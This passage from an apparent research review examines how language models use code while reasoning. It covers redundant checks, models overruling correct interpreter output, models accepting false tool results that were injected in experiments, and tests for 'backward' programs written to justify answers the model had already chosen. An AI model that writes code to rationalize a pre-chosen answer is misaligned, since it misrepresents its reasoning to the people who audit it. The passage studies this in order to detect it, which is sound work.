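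Guo and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, read every attempt that used a tool and judge whether the output added information, whether it was correct, and whether the system used it properly. An attempt counted as redundant confirmation if the output mainly repeated what the system had already concluded. It counted as a genuine contribution if the output was new, correct and properly used. Each label applies to a whole attempt, so the labels can't be used to count individual checks.

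On mathematics and logic questions, DeepEyesV2 used code in 15,175 attempts. The judge labelled 47.7% of them redundant and 40.4% genuine. The judge was told that new information should be rare, which may have led it to label some borderline cases redundant. Guo and colleagues reviewed a random 40% of the attempts by hand and report broad agreement with the judge.

They also ran DeepEyesV2 with a prompt that forbade code. In another version, they kept its programs but replaced each result with an empty placeholder before the model gave its final answer. The table shows the judge's labels and the accuracy under each condition.

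| Question set | Redundant | Genuine | Accuracy with code | Accuracy with results removed | Accuracy without code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 57.5% | 26.9% | 72.5% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| MathVerse | 43.9% | 50.3% | 52.2% | 48.0% | 48.6% |
| MathVision | 54.3% | 31.1% | 28.4% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| We-Math | 50.0% | 44.4% | 37.8% | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| DynaMath | 42.4% | 41.3% | 57.6% | 57.5% | 57.9% |
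| LogicVista | 63.5% | 21.0% | 48.1% | 47.2% | 49.2% |

MathVerse had the largest share of genuine contributions. It was also the only set where code improved accuracy, and the one where removing the results hurt most. On most of the other sets, the differences were within or close to the 1.3 points by which scores varied between repeated runs. The exception was We-Math, where DeepEyesV2 scored 5.3 points higher without code even though the judge found many genuine contributions.

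Across all six sets, DeepEyesV2 was right with code and wrong without it on 11.4% of questions, and the reverse on 11.6%. Some of these differences are ordinary variation between two runs of the same model, but the two rates are so close that any net benefit from code is probably small.

One reason may be that DeepEyesV2 didn't run code selectively. It ran code on all 1,000 MathVista questions, while Thyme ran it on just one and scored almost the same, 71.9%. When Thyme did use code for mathematics and logic, its use seems to have been better targeted. In a small sample of 123 such questions, it was right only with code on about 27 and right only without it on about 4.

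The judge often labelled code "genuine" when the system could answer correctly without it. Across all types of question, without code, DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of the cases in which the judge found a genuine contribution, and Thyme solved 79.4%. On OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the judge labelled 95.0% of Thyme's 363 attempts genuine, but Thyme answered 87.9% of the same questions correctly when it couldn't run code.

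Code can produce an answer that the model could also have reached without it. DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 1,626 tokens per MathVision question when it couldn't use code and 904 when it could. On MathVerse, the averages were 917 and 573. Without code, the model probably did in words some of what its programs would have done. So even if a model can answer a question correctly without code, the code it writes for that question isn't necessarily checking a guess.

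Code was also more useful on the hardest questions. Guo and colleagues trained a separate model on similar data without any tools. Between them, that model and DeepEyesV2 without code solved 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with code. On MathVision, where scores were lowest, they solved only 74.3%. A few of the questions solved only with code may have been lucky guesses, but the pattern fits the expectation from prose reasoning that code matters most when a model can't solve the problem unaided.

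### Guessing as a way to explore

Lin and Xu take a more favourable view of guessing and testing, one of three patterns they found in their model's use of code. In the other two, searches and long calculations, the code gives the model a result it didn't already have. In one search, the model turned a geometry problem into an equation with two whole-number parameters and had the code test every pair for a solution.

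Lin and Xu regard testing a guess as exploration, because the model reads the result and adjusts its plan. They saw this most often on problems that don't suit a standard algorithm. A check can be useful even when it doesn't change the first guess. In their example with the square root of 3, the tests left the candidate value unchanged but led the model to stop trying new cases and begin its proof.

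To see whether code helps on such problems, Lin and Xu took 512 hard competition problems and had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how far a standard algorithm would solve each one. They counted a problem as solved if any of 256 attempts was right. On the least algorithmic problems, the model with code solved about 9% more than the model without it. But the model with code had received extra training and the comparison model, the original Qwen3-8B, had not, so the training may explain part of the gain. Lin and Xu also don't report how often each pattern occurred, so the gain could have come from any of the three.

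Running more tests did not by itself improve accuracy, as the training variant that favoured early calls showed. On one difficult exam problem, that variant raised the median number of calls from 2 to 13, and a quarter of the attempts included more than 20. Lin and Xu read many of these attempts and found no trivial code written just to earn the reward.

Su and colleagues' rule would count the attempt with the square root of 3 as confirmatory, because a candidate value came before the code. But the model had more to learn from this check than from one in the lottery problem, where it had already worked through the counts twice. If that work made its answer 98% likely to be right, passing a strict check that only 5% of wrong answers pass would raise the probability to just 99.9%. A conjecture based on one simple case is much less certain, so passing the same check would raise its probability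 far more.

### Making the check cover the whole question

A model that checks its guesses also needs to avoid the mistake with 23, where the test was correct but too narrow. *AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem as testing whether an answer fits some local conditions while overlooking the full question, and presents a system designed to address it.

Before any code exists, a language model writes a request that lists the known facts, the mathematical object to examine, and the kind of result needed, such as a complete list, a total or a proven minimum. A second model turns the request into a call to a mathematics library. For the remainder problem, the first model could request every number up to 23 that meets the conditions, and the result would include 8.

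One of the published examples concerns the cost of some chocolate bars at c each and vanilla bars at c + 2. Jamie buys one chocolate and three vanilla bars, Kevin buys five chocolate bars, and the proposed total is 8c + 6. The system subtracts the proposed total from the real one and simplifies:

$$c + 3(c+2) + 5c - (8c+6) = c$$

The answer fails because the difference is not zero for some values of c. Keeping c as a symbol tests every price at once, while a program that tried only c = 0 would have accepted the answer.

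The system reconsiders the check only when an answer fails and the model can't find a better one. It may then widen the check, for example from a few candidates to the complete set. If a wrong answer passes the first check, the system accepts it and stops, so catching a guess like 23 depends on the model requesting the right check the first time.

Zou and colleagues tested the system on 170 competition problems with seven configurations of DeepSeek, GPT and Gemini models. It turned 18.4% of wrong answers into right ones and 2.8% of right answers into wrong ones. The corresponding rates were 12.2% and 4.2% for an earlier method, in which the model writes its own verification program and gets feedback from Python. Zou and colleagues suggest that fewer wrong answers passed narrow checks, but these rates can't establish that. More than four-fifths of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and the rates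 don't show how many of those passed a check and how many failed one but the model couldn't correct them. The new system also differs from the earlier method in several ways besides the scope of its checks.

The benefit of checking depended heavily on how accurate the initial answers were. When DeepSeek-Flash answered without extended reasoning, checking raised its accuracy from 44.1% to 61.2%. With extended reasoning, checking raised it from 88.8% to 89.4%, or one more problem out of 170. Every other method Zou and colleagues tried lowered accuracy below 88.8%. Having the model review its answer against a checklist reduced it to 81.8%. When most answers are already right, there are few errors to fix and many correct answers that a check could wrongly reject.

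## Models that overrule the output of their own code

Checking an answer with code helps only if the model acts on the result. In tool-integrated reasoning, the model writes the final answer itself, so it can give a different answer even when the code's output is correct. GPT-4o did this after a user suggested a wrong answer, but models also do it with no hint in the prompt. In *When to Trust Tools?*, Xu, Ji and colleagues studied this failure in open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, all trained to use Python on mathematics problems.

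### A correct 17 and an answer of 18

Their main example asks for the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9, and wants that distance squared. The squared distance to any point on the curve is x² + y². If u stands for x², this becomes:

$$u+\left(\frac{u}{2}-9\right)^2=\frac{u^2}{4}-8u+81=\frac{(u-16)^2}{4}+17$$

The squared term can't be negative, so the smallest value is 17, at u = 16. A short constructed program finds the same minimum by trying many points:

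```python
def squared_distance(x):
    y = x**2 / 2 - 9
    return x**2 + y**2

print(min(squared_distance(n / 100) for n in range(1001)))    # prints 17.0
```

The model's own code also returned 17, but its prose reasoning had led to 18, and it answered 18. Checking the point (4, −1) would have ruled out 18 as the minimum, because the point is on the curve and its squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17.

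### How often wrong answers conflicted with the code

To find out how common such cases are, Xu and colleagues had a language model judge more than 32,000 attempts. The judge was given the correct answer and a worked solution, and decided whether the model's reasoning conflicted with the program's output and, if so, which of the two the model had followed. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict. The model kept its own conclusion in over half of these conflicts and followed the output in the rest.

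When a model rejects its code's output and keeps a wrong conclusion, the output may have been wrong too. Xu and colleagues therefore separately counted the wrong answers that followed a correct output, the "Tool Ignored" cases. These made up at least 15% of the errors for each of four models on each of four problem sets.

The 15% is a share of errors, and the share of all answers is much smaller. Several of the models solved about 82% of MATH-500, so 15% of their errors would be about 2.7% of their answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where models of the same size solved 40–47%, the same share of errors would be 8–9% of answers. These figures could be higher, since 15% is a minimum.

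The "Tool Ignored" label can also include cases in which the model didn't reject the code's output. For that count, the judge only has to check whether the output was correct, not whether the model noticed a disagreement and rejected the output. The label would therefore include a model that used a correct decimal but converted it to the wrong fraction, as GPT-4o did with the geography students.

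Xu and colleagues don't report checking the judge's labels by hand, but a similar task gives some idea of how reliable they might be. In *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label wrong answers by whether the tool's evidence supported them, contradicted them or was irrelevant. On a sample of 100, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators 72% of the time. Labels with that much error could still establish that the failure is common, but the 15% minimum is approximate.

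Some of the models also had permission to overrule their code. The prompt for SimpleTIR, which Xu and colleagues tested in two sizes, calls the result of running code "only auxiliary" and says the model can choose whether to believe it. A model with that instruction may reject more outputs than one told to take its answer from the program.

The judge's method works best when the output is short, because a model is unlikely to miss a single number. When the output is long, the model may never have read the correct value. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents that run a geochemistry simulator, whose reports can exceed 800,000 characters. Some agents received the whole report, while others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents with the table of contents gave it as their answer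 less often. A model can overrule an output only if it saw that output, so an audit of such agents has to check what they read.

### Deciding when to accept the output

A model is right to overrule its code when the code is wrong, as with the juice program that printed 6. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) warns that a program that runs without errors but has faulty logic can lead a model to stop reasoning too early and give a wrong answer. A count of errors leaves out cases where a model rejects such a program and solves the problem correctly.

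The remedy that Xu and colleagues propose therefore tries to identify which outputs deserve trust. Whenever the model runs a program, the system pauses it and calculates how confident it was while writing the code. For each token, the confidence p is the probability of the model's most likely choice. The score for a program of n tokens is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

$$C=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_n\right)^{1/n}$$

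A geometric mean is more sensitive to low values than an ordinary average. Suppose a program has 50 tokens, 49 with a confidence of 0.99 and one with a confidence of 0.2. The ordinary average is 0.974, but the geometric mean is 0.959. The system's threshold is 0.96, so this one doubtful token would be just enough to fail the program.

If the program passes, the system adds a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that it is confident in the code and should believe the result. If the program fails, the system instead adds a suggestion to improve the code or change the reasoning. The model then continues, with no extra training.

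Xu and colleagues tested this on eight models and five problem sets. Each model's average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 points, with the largest gain for ReTool-32B, from 61.7% to 69.2%. Cases where a model ignored its code's correct output became a smaller share of the errors but did not disappear. Much of the improvement in the four models with 7 billion parameters came from Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, where they gained 10.3–16.6 points, compared with 1.1–3.0 on MATH-500.

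The gains can't all be credited to models accepting correct outputs, because the other added sentence gives a model a second try when its code is doubtful. Accuracy was significantly worse when Xu and colleagues set the threshold so low that the model accepted every output, and it also fell when they set the threshold so high that the model reconsidered every time. Models therefore do best when they accept some outputs and reconsider others.

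The score measures the model's confidence in the code it wrote, not whether that code solves the problem. A backward program that sets a variable to 18 and prints it leaves very little room for uncertainty, so it could pass easily, and the system would then tell the model to trust its own guess.

*CoRT* (2025) describes a similar failure, "code result distrust", in which models recheck an interpreter's results by hand. Its remedy is a hint that the model doesn't need to doubt Python's calculations, though it can still question the program's logic.

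### Accepting a false result

A model that always believed its tools would have the opposite problem. *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 31 fairly easy problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory. The models called ready-made tools, such as one for integration, instead of writing programs. Hidden software replaced at most one tool result per attempt with a false one.

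The table shows how many attempts ended in a correct answer. It excludes attempts in which the false result never reached the model and a few that the experimenters couldn't grade.

| Condition | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| True results, no checking step | 28 of 28 | 31 of 31 |
| One false result, no checking step | 21 of 29 (72.4%) | 22 of 27 (81.5%) |
| One false result, compulsory review | 28 of 28 | 27 of 27 |
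| One false result, optional fresh reviewer | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 20 of 25 (80.0%) |
| One false result, optional check by another method | 23 of 29 (79.3%) | 22 of 26 (84.6%) |

In one problem, Haiku had to integrate 4x² from 1 to 3. The correct result is 104/3, or about 34.7, but the tool returned 156/5, or 31.2, and Haiku reported that. When the experimenters made it review its work before finishing, it worked out the integral by hand, noticed the mismatch and corrected the answer. In another problem, Sonnet had to find the remainder when 84 × 86 + 16 is divided by 19. It correctly calculated the sum as 7,240 but then gave the remainder as 0, as the tool had. The remainder is 1, because 19 × 381 is 7,239.

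The optional checks helped little, mainly because the models rarely asked for them. They called the fresh reviewer in only 7 of 54 attempts, and the answer was correct in all 7. The compulsory review did little harm, as each model wrongly questioned a true result in only one of 31 attempts.

These results come from a small number of problems, and the improvement from the compulsory review was statistically significant only for Haiku. The setting also made recovery easier. The models could have solved the problems without tools, and because only one result was false, a model that repeated the call received the true value. The model repeated the call in 11 of the 55 attempts with a compulsory review.

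In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a code executor and 300 arithmetic problems, then altered every number that the code printed. In the milder version, they multiplied or divided the numbers by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. With a factor of 1.5, for example, a printed 120 would become 180, 80, −180 or −80.

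On average, the models gave the false value as their answer in 35.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 93.6% of the problems without a tool. The average was still 33.5% on problems that the models could solve without a tool.

In about a third of these runs, the model took its answer from the code's output even though it could have found the right answer alone. The experiments on prose suggest that models tend to settle early on answers they can reach without help. But a model that can answer a question without code has not necessarily committed to that answer, so a model that could have written its program backward may still take its answer from the output.

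Yang and colleagues read the full reasoning of two Qwen3 models in the runs where the models adopted a false value. In these runs, the models had often worked out the correct value and recognized that the code disagreed with it. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 87.9% of the smaller model's runs and 96.0% of the larger one's, and it included the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, respectively.

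In a test, six models gave the false values in place of the right answer 40.2% of the time when the values came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same values in the prompt. The two conditions also differed in whether the models could use a tool, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to trust in code.

Telling models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls lowered the 40.2% to 30.4% and barely changed their accuracy when results were true. Older models handled warnings less well. In *Tools Fail* (2024), which tested faulty calculators, smaller models such as GPT-3.5 mostly trusted wrong outputs, but they rejected many correct ones once the prompt gave them reason for doubt.

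### Why both failures can look common

Models in Xu and colleagues' study mostly kept their own conclusions when their code's output disagreed, while those in Yang and colleagues' study often gave up correct answers for false outputs. The studies used different models and problems, and they also selected cases differently. Xu and colleagues examined wrong answers from models with a working interpreter. This excludes cases where a model dropped a mistaken conclusion for a correct output, because its final answer was then right. Yang and colleagues made every output false, so models were always wrong when they followed their code and often right when they overruled it. Neither study measures how often models overrule their code in ordinary use, across both right and wrong answers.

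Zhao and colleagues come closer, because they ran an early-answer test before and after each tool call. They gave three open models Python and a Wikipedia search for multiple-choice questions, and measured the probability each model assigned to each option at both points.

Tools helped Qwen3-Coder-30B overall, raising the average probability of the correct option by 17.2 points per call, but they sometimes did harm when the model had started with the right answer. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's initial confidence with an estimate of how much support the tool would provide, based on the outcomes of similar cases. When the model's confidence was higher than that estimate, 15.2% of calls turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 0.5% of the other calls.

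The contrast is less striking than it looks, because a model can lose only a right answer that it already has. In roughly 67,000 of the 84,347 calls, the correct option started with a probability below 5%. When a model starts out very confident, its probability can also fall further. To allow for this, Zhao and colleagues shuffled the observed changes among questions of similar difficulty and counted how often the correct option would have dropped from above 50% to below it. In the high-confidence group, this happened in 10.2% of the shuffled calls and 15.3% of the real ones. Chance could therefore explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

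A tool can do this kind of harm even when its result is correct. In one question, the model had to evaluate C(85, 82), the number of ways to choose 82 things from 85. The correct option was that 98,770 and C(85, 3) were both right, and the model gave it a probability of 0.99. It then ran Python, which returned 98,770 for both C(85, 82) and C(85, 3). The model switched to an option with only the number, because it considered a single value more direct, and gave that option a probability of 0.99.

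To test whether presentation matters, human annotators rewrote misleading information from failed runs as short clues. The researchers added these to questions that a model had been answering correctly and confidently. When the clue appeared as a tool's report, the models switched to a wrong answer 49.8% of the time on average. A warning that tools can be wrong lowered this to 19.1%. Both rates are probably higher than they would be for typical errors, because the clues came from runs that had already misled Qwen3-Coder-30B. The difference between the rates is more informative because the clues were the same with and without the warning.

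### Where an overruled answer came from

If a program returns 17 and the model answers 18, the answer did not come from that program, regardless of when the model chose it. The model may have settled on 18 before it wrote any code, or it may have read the 17, reworked the problem by hand and made a mistake. In the C(85, 82) question, the wrong choice clearly came after the run, because the model had favoured the correct option until then. Xu and colleagues didn't test what their models would have answered just before running the code, so their audit can't show whether a model chose its answer before or after the run.

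An overruled output is also evidence that the model did not write the program to fit an answer it had already chosen. A program written to fit an answer of 18 would normally print 18. The code in Xu's example did the calculation properly, and the model disregarded the result. An overruled output is easier to catch than a hard-coded answer because a reader only has to compare the output with the final answer.

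Hwang, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code*, automated that comparison on competition mathematics by checking whether a model's final answer appeared in the output of any program it had run. It did in 88.4% of attempts by ReTool-32B, one of the models in Xu's study, and in 74.3% of attempts by rStar2-Agent-14B. The models overruled everything their code had printed in at most the remaining 11.6% and 25.7% of attempts, because those also include attempts in which the code supplied only an intermediate value or the model ran no code.

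Hwang and colleagues then trained a small model, THINC-4B, to write a brief plan in prose and do everything else in code. It writes no prose between one program and the next, so it has little opportunity to dispute an output, and its final answer appeared in the code's output in 99.2% of attempts. This figure doesn't show how often the code computed the answer, because a program that only prints an answer the model typed in would also count.

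## Changing the program or its output to see whether the answer follows

A model's final answer can match its program's output even if the model chose that answer before writing any code. An experimenter can test whether the answer depends on the program by changing the program or its output and checking whether the answer changes too. If the code prints 47, the experimenter replaces it with 53, and the model still answers 47, then the model didn't take its answer from the output.

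*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on structures simpler than programs, such as checklists. Twelve open models filled in a structure and then gave an answer. A fixed rule determines the correct answer from the structure, so every edit to the structure has exactly one correct result.

### Editing a checklist to see whether the grade changes

One of the four tasks is to grade students' chemistry answers. The model marks each point on a checklist as true or false, and the grade is the number of points marked true. In one example, Qwen-3 8B marked seven of eight points as true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of the seven to false, put the edited checklist in place of the original, and had the model write only the grade. It wrote 6, so its answer followed the edit.

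In the other tasks, a model checks a claim by answering yes-or-no questions about it, checks a statement about a table by writing a query, or predicts what a short Python function returns by listing the values of its variables line by line. For example, one function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the list includes y = 4, and the function returns 8. If an experimenter changes y = 4 to y = 7 in the list, a model that relies on the list should answer 14.

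Somov and colleagues calculate two scores. Agreement before the edit is the share of attempts in which the model's answer is the one its own structure implies. Agreement before and after is the share in which the answer fits the structure both times. If C is the rule, m the structure and y the answer, and an asterisk marks the versions after the edit, the scores over N attempts are:

$$F_{\text{before}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i)=y_i\right]$$

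$$F_{\text{both}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\left[C(m_i)=y_i \text{ and } C(m_i^{*})=y_i^{*}\right]$$

The gap between the scores is the share of attempts in which the answer agreed with the model's own structure but didn't follow the edit. Somov and colleagues put the average gap at around 18–23 points on three of the tasks. It was about 7 points on the tables. Individual models varied widely:

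| Model | Task | Agreement before | Agreement before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Code execution | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Code execution | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-235B | Fact-checking | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Grading | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Tables | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On code execution, Qwen3-235B failed to follow the edit in 58 of every 74 attempts in which its answer had agreed with its own list. It could still see the function and probably worked out the result from that. The results for grading and fact-checking fit this explanation. Without a checklist, the models averaged only 27% correct on grading, and the strongest models mostly followed edits to the checklist. On fact-checking, the models averaged 82% correct without a checklist and often kept their verdict when the checklist changed.

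A small gap doesn't always mean that a model relies on its structure. Llama 3.2 3B had no gap on the tables because its answers never agreed with its queries.

Failing to follow an edit isn't always a fault, either. The function still returns 8 for an input of 3, so a model that ignores the false y = 7 gives the right answer to the original question. To test whether models were unsure whether to follow the edit or the original question, Somov and colleagues told two models that the structure might have been altered and should take priority. On code execution, Qwen-3 8B's agreement before and after the edit stayed at 0.30 even with the strongest wording, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose only from 0.22 to 0.25. Training the models to follow edits raised the scores to 0.37 and 0.34. Unclear instructions therefore explain little of the failure, at least in these two models.

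### Letting a tool apply the rule

In a further experiment, eight of the models passed their checklist, query or list of values to a tool instead of writing the answer themselves. The tool applied the rule, and its result counted as the answer. The gap fell below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. Some of the smallest models still did badly, partly because they had trouble writing correct tool calls. Gemma-2 2B, for example, had a gap of 0.26 on grading.

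With the tool, the models no longer had to apply the rule, which some found hard, and they could no longer give an answer that contradicted the structure. Somov and colleagues think that the difficulty of applying the rule explains much of the original gap, but that on code execution the tool mainly stopped capable models from bypassing their lists. We can't tell from the smaller gap alone how much each change contributed.

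Either way, the tool ensures that the answer follows from the structure, just as an interpreter ensures that the output follows from the program. It doesn't show how the model arrived at the structure. Suppose a model reads a student's work, decides that it deserves a 6, and then marks six points on a checklist as true to justify that grade. The tool counts them and returns 6. If an experimenter changes one of those marks to false and the model passes on the edited list, the tool returns 5. The model does perfectly on both scores. The edit can't reveal that the model chose the grade first, because it tests only how the model uses a completed checklist.

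The same applies to a typed-in answer such as "packs = 7", because a model that reports the program's output will change its answer whenever the experimenter changes the 7. To detect a backward program, the experimenter also needs to know what the model would have answered before it wrote the code.

### Asking for the answer at four points

The early-answer test can supply this. Consider a constructed problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? A model might write:

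```python
count = 0
for n in range(1, 101):
    if n % 3 == 0 or n % 5 == 0:
        count += 1
print(count)                  # prints 47
```

The experimenter stops the model at four points and asks for its answer each time. Each request should be made in a separate copy of the attempt, so that the forced answer doesn't stay in the text and influence what the model writes next.

If the model answers 47 before it writes any code, it didn't need the program to find the answer. It may have calculated 33 + 20 − 6 in its prose, or worked out the answer only when asked. If 47 first appears midway through the code, the model may have solved the problem in a comment, as GPT-4o-mini often did. If 47 first appears after the code but before the output, the model may have traced the loop itself. If it appears only after the output, the model probably got it from the program.

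Asking a model for an answer does not show whether it has decided to run code. In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found that changing a single verb in a request, such as "write" to "discuss", could switch Qwen3-8B from calling a tool to replying in text. They could also switch the decision by altering the model's internal state before it wrote its first token. A model may therefore decide to run code before it has an answer to check.

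Two other methods don't require stopping the model, but both have drawbacks. *ANTE* (2026) instructs coding agents to begin every response by predicting whether their next check will pass and saying whether they stand by the prediction. This record is easy to collect, but the instruction may change how an agent works. A probe could instead detect the answer in the model's internal state, but information there may not affect what the model writes. For *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained a small model to explain code and a classifier to read the correct label from the model's state during the explanation. The classifier was right 98.6% of the time, yet the explanations described unrelated algorithms.

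Output substitution follows the early questions. The program runs as normal, but the model reads 53 instead of 47 and then continues to its final answer. The model followed the output if it answers 53, but not if it answers 47. A third value, such as 50, shows that the false output had some effect, but not that the model adopted it. Yang and colleagues replaced outputs this way but did not ask for an answer just before the code, so their results can't show which answers the models had already chosen.

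### What the two tests show together

In an invented example, a model solves 200 problems by writing programs. The answer it gives just before writing the code matches its final answer on 120 of them. When a false output replaces the program's real one, the model's final answer stays the same on 60 of those 120 problems and on 10 of the other 80.

| | Final answer unchanged by a false output | Final answer changed | Total |
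|---|---|---|---|
| Early answer matched | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Early answer differed | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| Total | 70 | 130 | 200 |

On 60 problems, the model could give its answer before writing the code and kept that answer when the code's output differed from it. The programs for these problems are the most likely to have been written to justify an answer already chosen.

On another 60, the model also had the answer early but dropped it when it read a different output. It may have been testing a tentative guess, like the conjectures Lin and Xu describe, or it may trust code too much. Either way, the output could still change its answer, so the model had not committed to it and the programs are not backward.

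On 70 problems, the early answer differed from the final one, and the final answer changed when the program's output changed. The model used the program to get its answer on these problems, but an answer reached this way can still be wrong. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* traced 36.0% of a model's wrong answers on 60 competition problems to code that ran without errors but had faulty logic.

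On the remaining 10 problems, the model had a different answer before the code but ignored the false output. It may have found its final answer in a comment or by tracing the code, or it may have distrusted the 53 and counted again by hand. The questions midway through the code and just before the output would help distinguish these cases.

If the experimenter used only the early-answer test, they would find matching answers on 120 of the 200 problems (60%) and might conclude that the model wrote all 120 programs to justify answers it had already chosen. But on half of those problems, the output could still change the answer. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives another reason for caution, because it found that answers with and without a chain of thought matched mostly on questions where the model held a strong belief, while unfaithful reasoning was more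 likely where its belief was weak.

Output substitution alone would leave 70 answers (35%) unchanged. That is close to the 30% of problems on which both tests point to commitment, but only because of the numbers chosen here. If the model had often recounted by hand after a suspicious output, the 10 answers on which only substitution points to commitment could easily have been 50. Substitution can't distinguish an early decision from a late recalculation because it doesn't show when the model found its answer.

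Some of the 60 candidates may not be backward programs, because they may solve the problem from scratch, as the loop that counts to 100 does. If 45 of the 60 still gave correct answers when rerun with new numbers, the strongest candidates would be the other 15, or 7.5% of all the problems. Some of those 15 might be ordinary mistakes.

### Choosing a false output and repeating the test

The false output has to be believable. A model can reject an output of 4,700 at once, because there are only 100 numbers to count. An output of 53 is much more plausible, since it comes from adding the 33 multiples of 3 to the 20 multiples of 5 without subtracting the six numbers that are multiples of both.

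The false output also has to differ from the model's early answer. If the model had made the same mistake and already chosen 53, it would seem to follow an output of 53 when it had only kept its own answer.

A model often gives different answers when it is asked the same question again, so one run with each output isn't enough. Suppose the experimenter continues an attempt ten times after the real output and ten times after the false one. If the model gives its original answer in all ten runs with the real output and in nine with the false one, the output hardly matters. If the counts are ten and one, the answer depends heavily on the output. If they are six and five, the model is inconsistent, and a single pair of runs could have suggested either conclusion.

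### Programs written from a given answer

The test also needs cases where the experimenter knows that the answer came before the program. The easiest way to create them is to give a model both the question and the answer and have it write a program that leads to that answer.

In reverse chain-of-thought generation, developers give a model a question and its answer, and the model writes prose reasoning to connect them. They usually do this to create training data where nobody has written out the steps. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly the answer shapes such reasoning. They took prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used a stronger model's responses as the answers. For comparison, they also had the target model write reasoning without seeing the answer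 and, at the opposite extreme, used the answer itself as the reasoning.

One of their measures counts distinctive words from the answer that reappear in the reasoning. Another measures how much easier the answer is to predict after reading the reasoning. The third compares the model's uncertainty about each token of the reasoning with and without the answer in view. If Q is the question, A the answer, r the T tokens of the reasoning, and H the uncertainty about the next token, the measure is:

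$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[H(r_t\mid Q,r_{<t})-H(r_t\mid Q,A,r_{<t})\right]$$

For code, this could show which lines depend on the answer. In the problem with 38 bottles of juice, a model about to fill in the number of six-packs might assign equal probability to every value from 0 to 6, an uncertainty of about 2.8 bits. If the model is given the answer, 7 packs, only five six-packs will fit, and the uncertainty falls almost to zero. A line that copies the 38 from the question would be about as predictable with or without the answer.

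Peng and colleagues also told the model not to reveal the answer until the end. The reasoning then contained fewer words from the answer, but the answer reduced the model's uncertainty at each token more than before. They suggest that the model had to keep track of the answer to avoid it. The answers in their experiments were mostly chatbot responses rather than single numbers, so the effect may not carry over to code. Still, the known cases should include programs with a disguised answer, because a test that detects only "packs = 7" would miss them.

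Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, used known cases to check a measure of early commitment. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a small open model, to write reasoning for problems whose prompts already contained the answer. They then compared the probability of its answer with the reasoning present (p₁) and without it (p₀):

$$\text{necessity}=\frac{\ln p_1-\ln p_0}{-(\ln p_1+\ln p_0)}$$

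A score near 1 means the model needed the reasoning, and a score near 0 means it didn't. As training went on, the score increasingly distinguished this model from the original. That was a fairly easy case, because the prompt still contained the answer when the researchers removed the reasoning, so the model only had to copy it. A real backward program would not come with a prompt that contains the answer. The score also exaggerates small changes when a model is already confident. If the probability rises from 0.90 to 0.99, the score is 0.83, although the model was nearly sure without the reasoning. Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by comparing each model with a baseline instead of relying on the raw score.

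Supplying the answer in the prompt makes the early-answer test just as easy to pass, but it is still useful for checking output substitution. Suppose the prompt gives a model the answer 47, and the experimenter then replaces the program's output with a false 53. If the model often switches to 53, then false output can replace even an answer the model had from the start, and substitution will fail to detect some answers that models held firmly until the experimenter changed the output.

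Wrong answers are better for testing whether experimenters can recognise a backward program from its code. A model that has to justify 53 might write:

```python
print(100 // 3 + 100 // 5)    # prints 53
```

The program does real arithmetic with numbers from the question, so a search for typed-in answers would not find it. Its mistake is also one a careless programmer might make, so the experimenter would have to compare how often the model writes this program with and without the 53 in the prompt, as with the answers suggested to GPT-4o.

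A model that has already chosen a wrong answer may still write correct code. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) predicts that a model steered towards a wrong answer will either invent false premises or state true ones and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow. In code, a false premise could be a wrong value or formula, and a conclusion that doesn't follow would be an answer that contradicts the output of a sound program.

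Experimenters also need programs that the model can't have written to fit an answer it had already chosen. They could get these with Amonkar and colleagues' method, which hides the real values until the program runs. If a test flagged many of these programs as backward, those results would be false alarms.

### When the test changes what the model does

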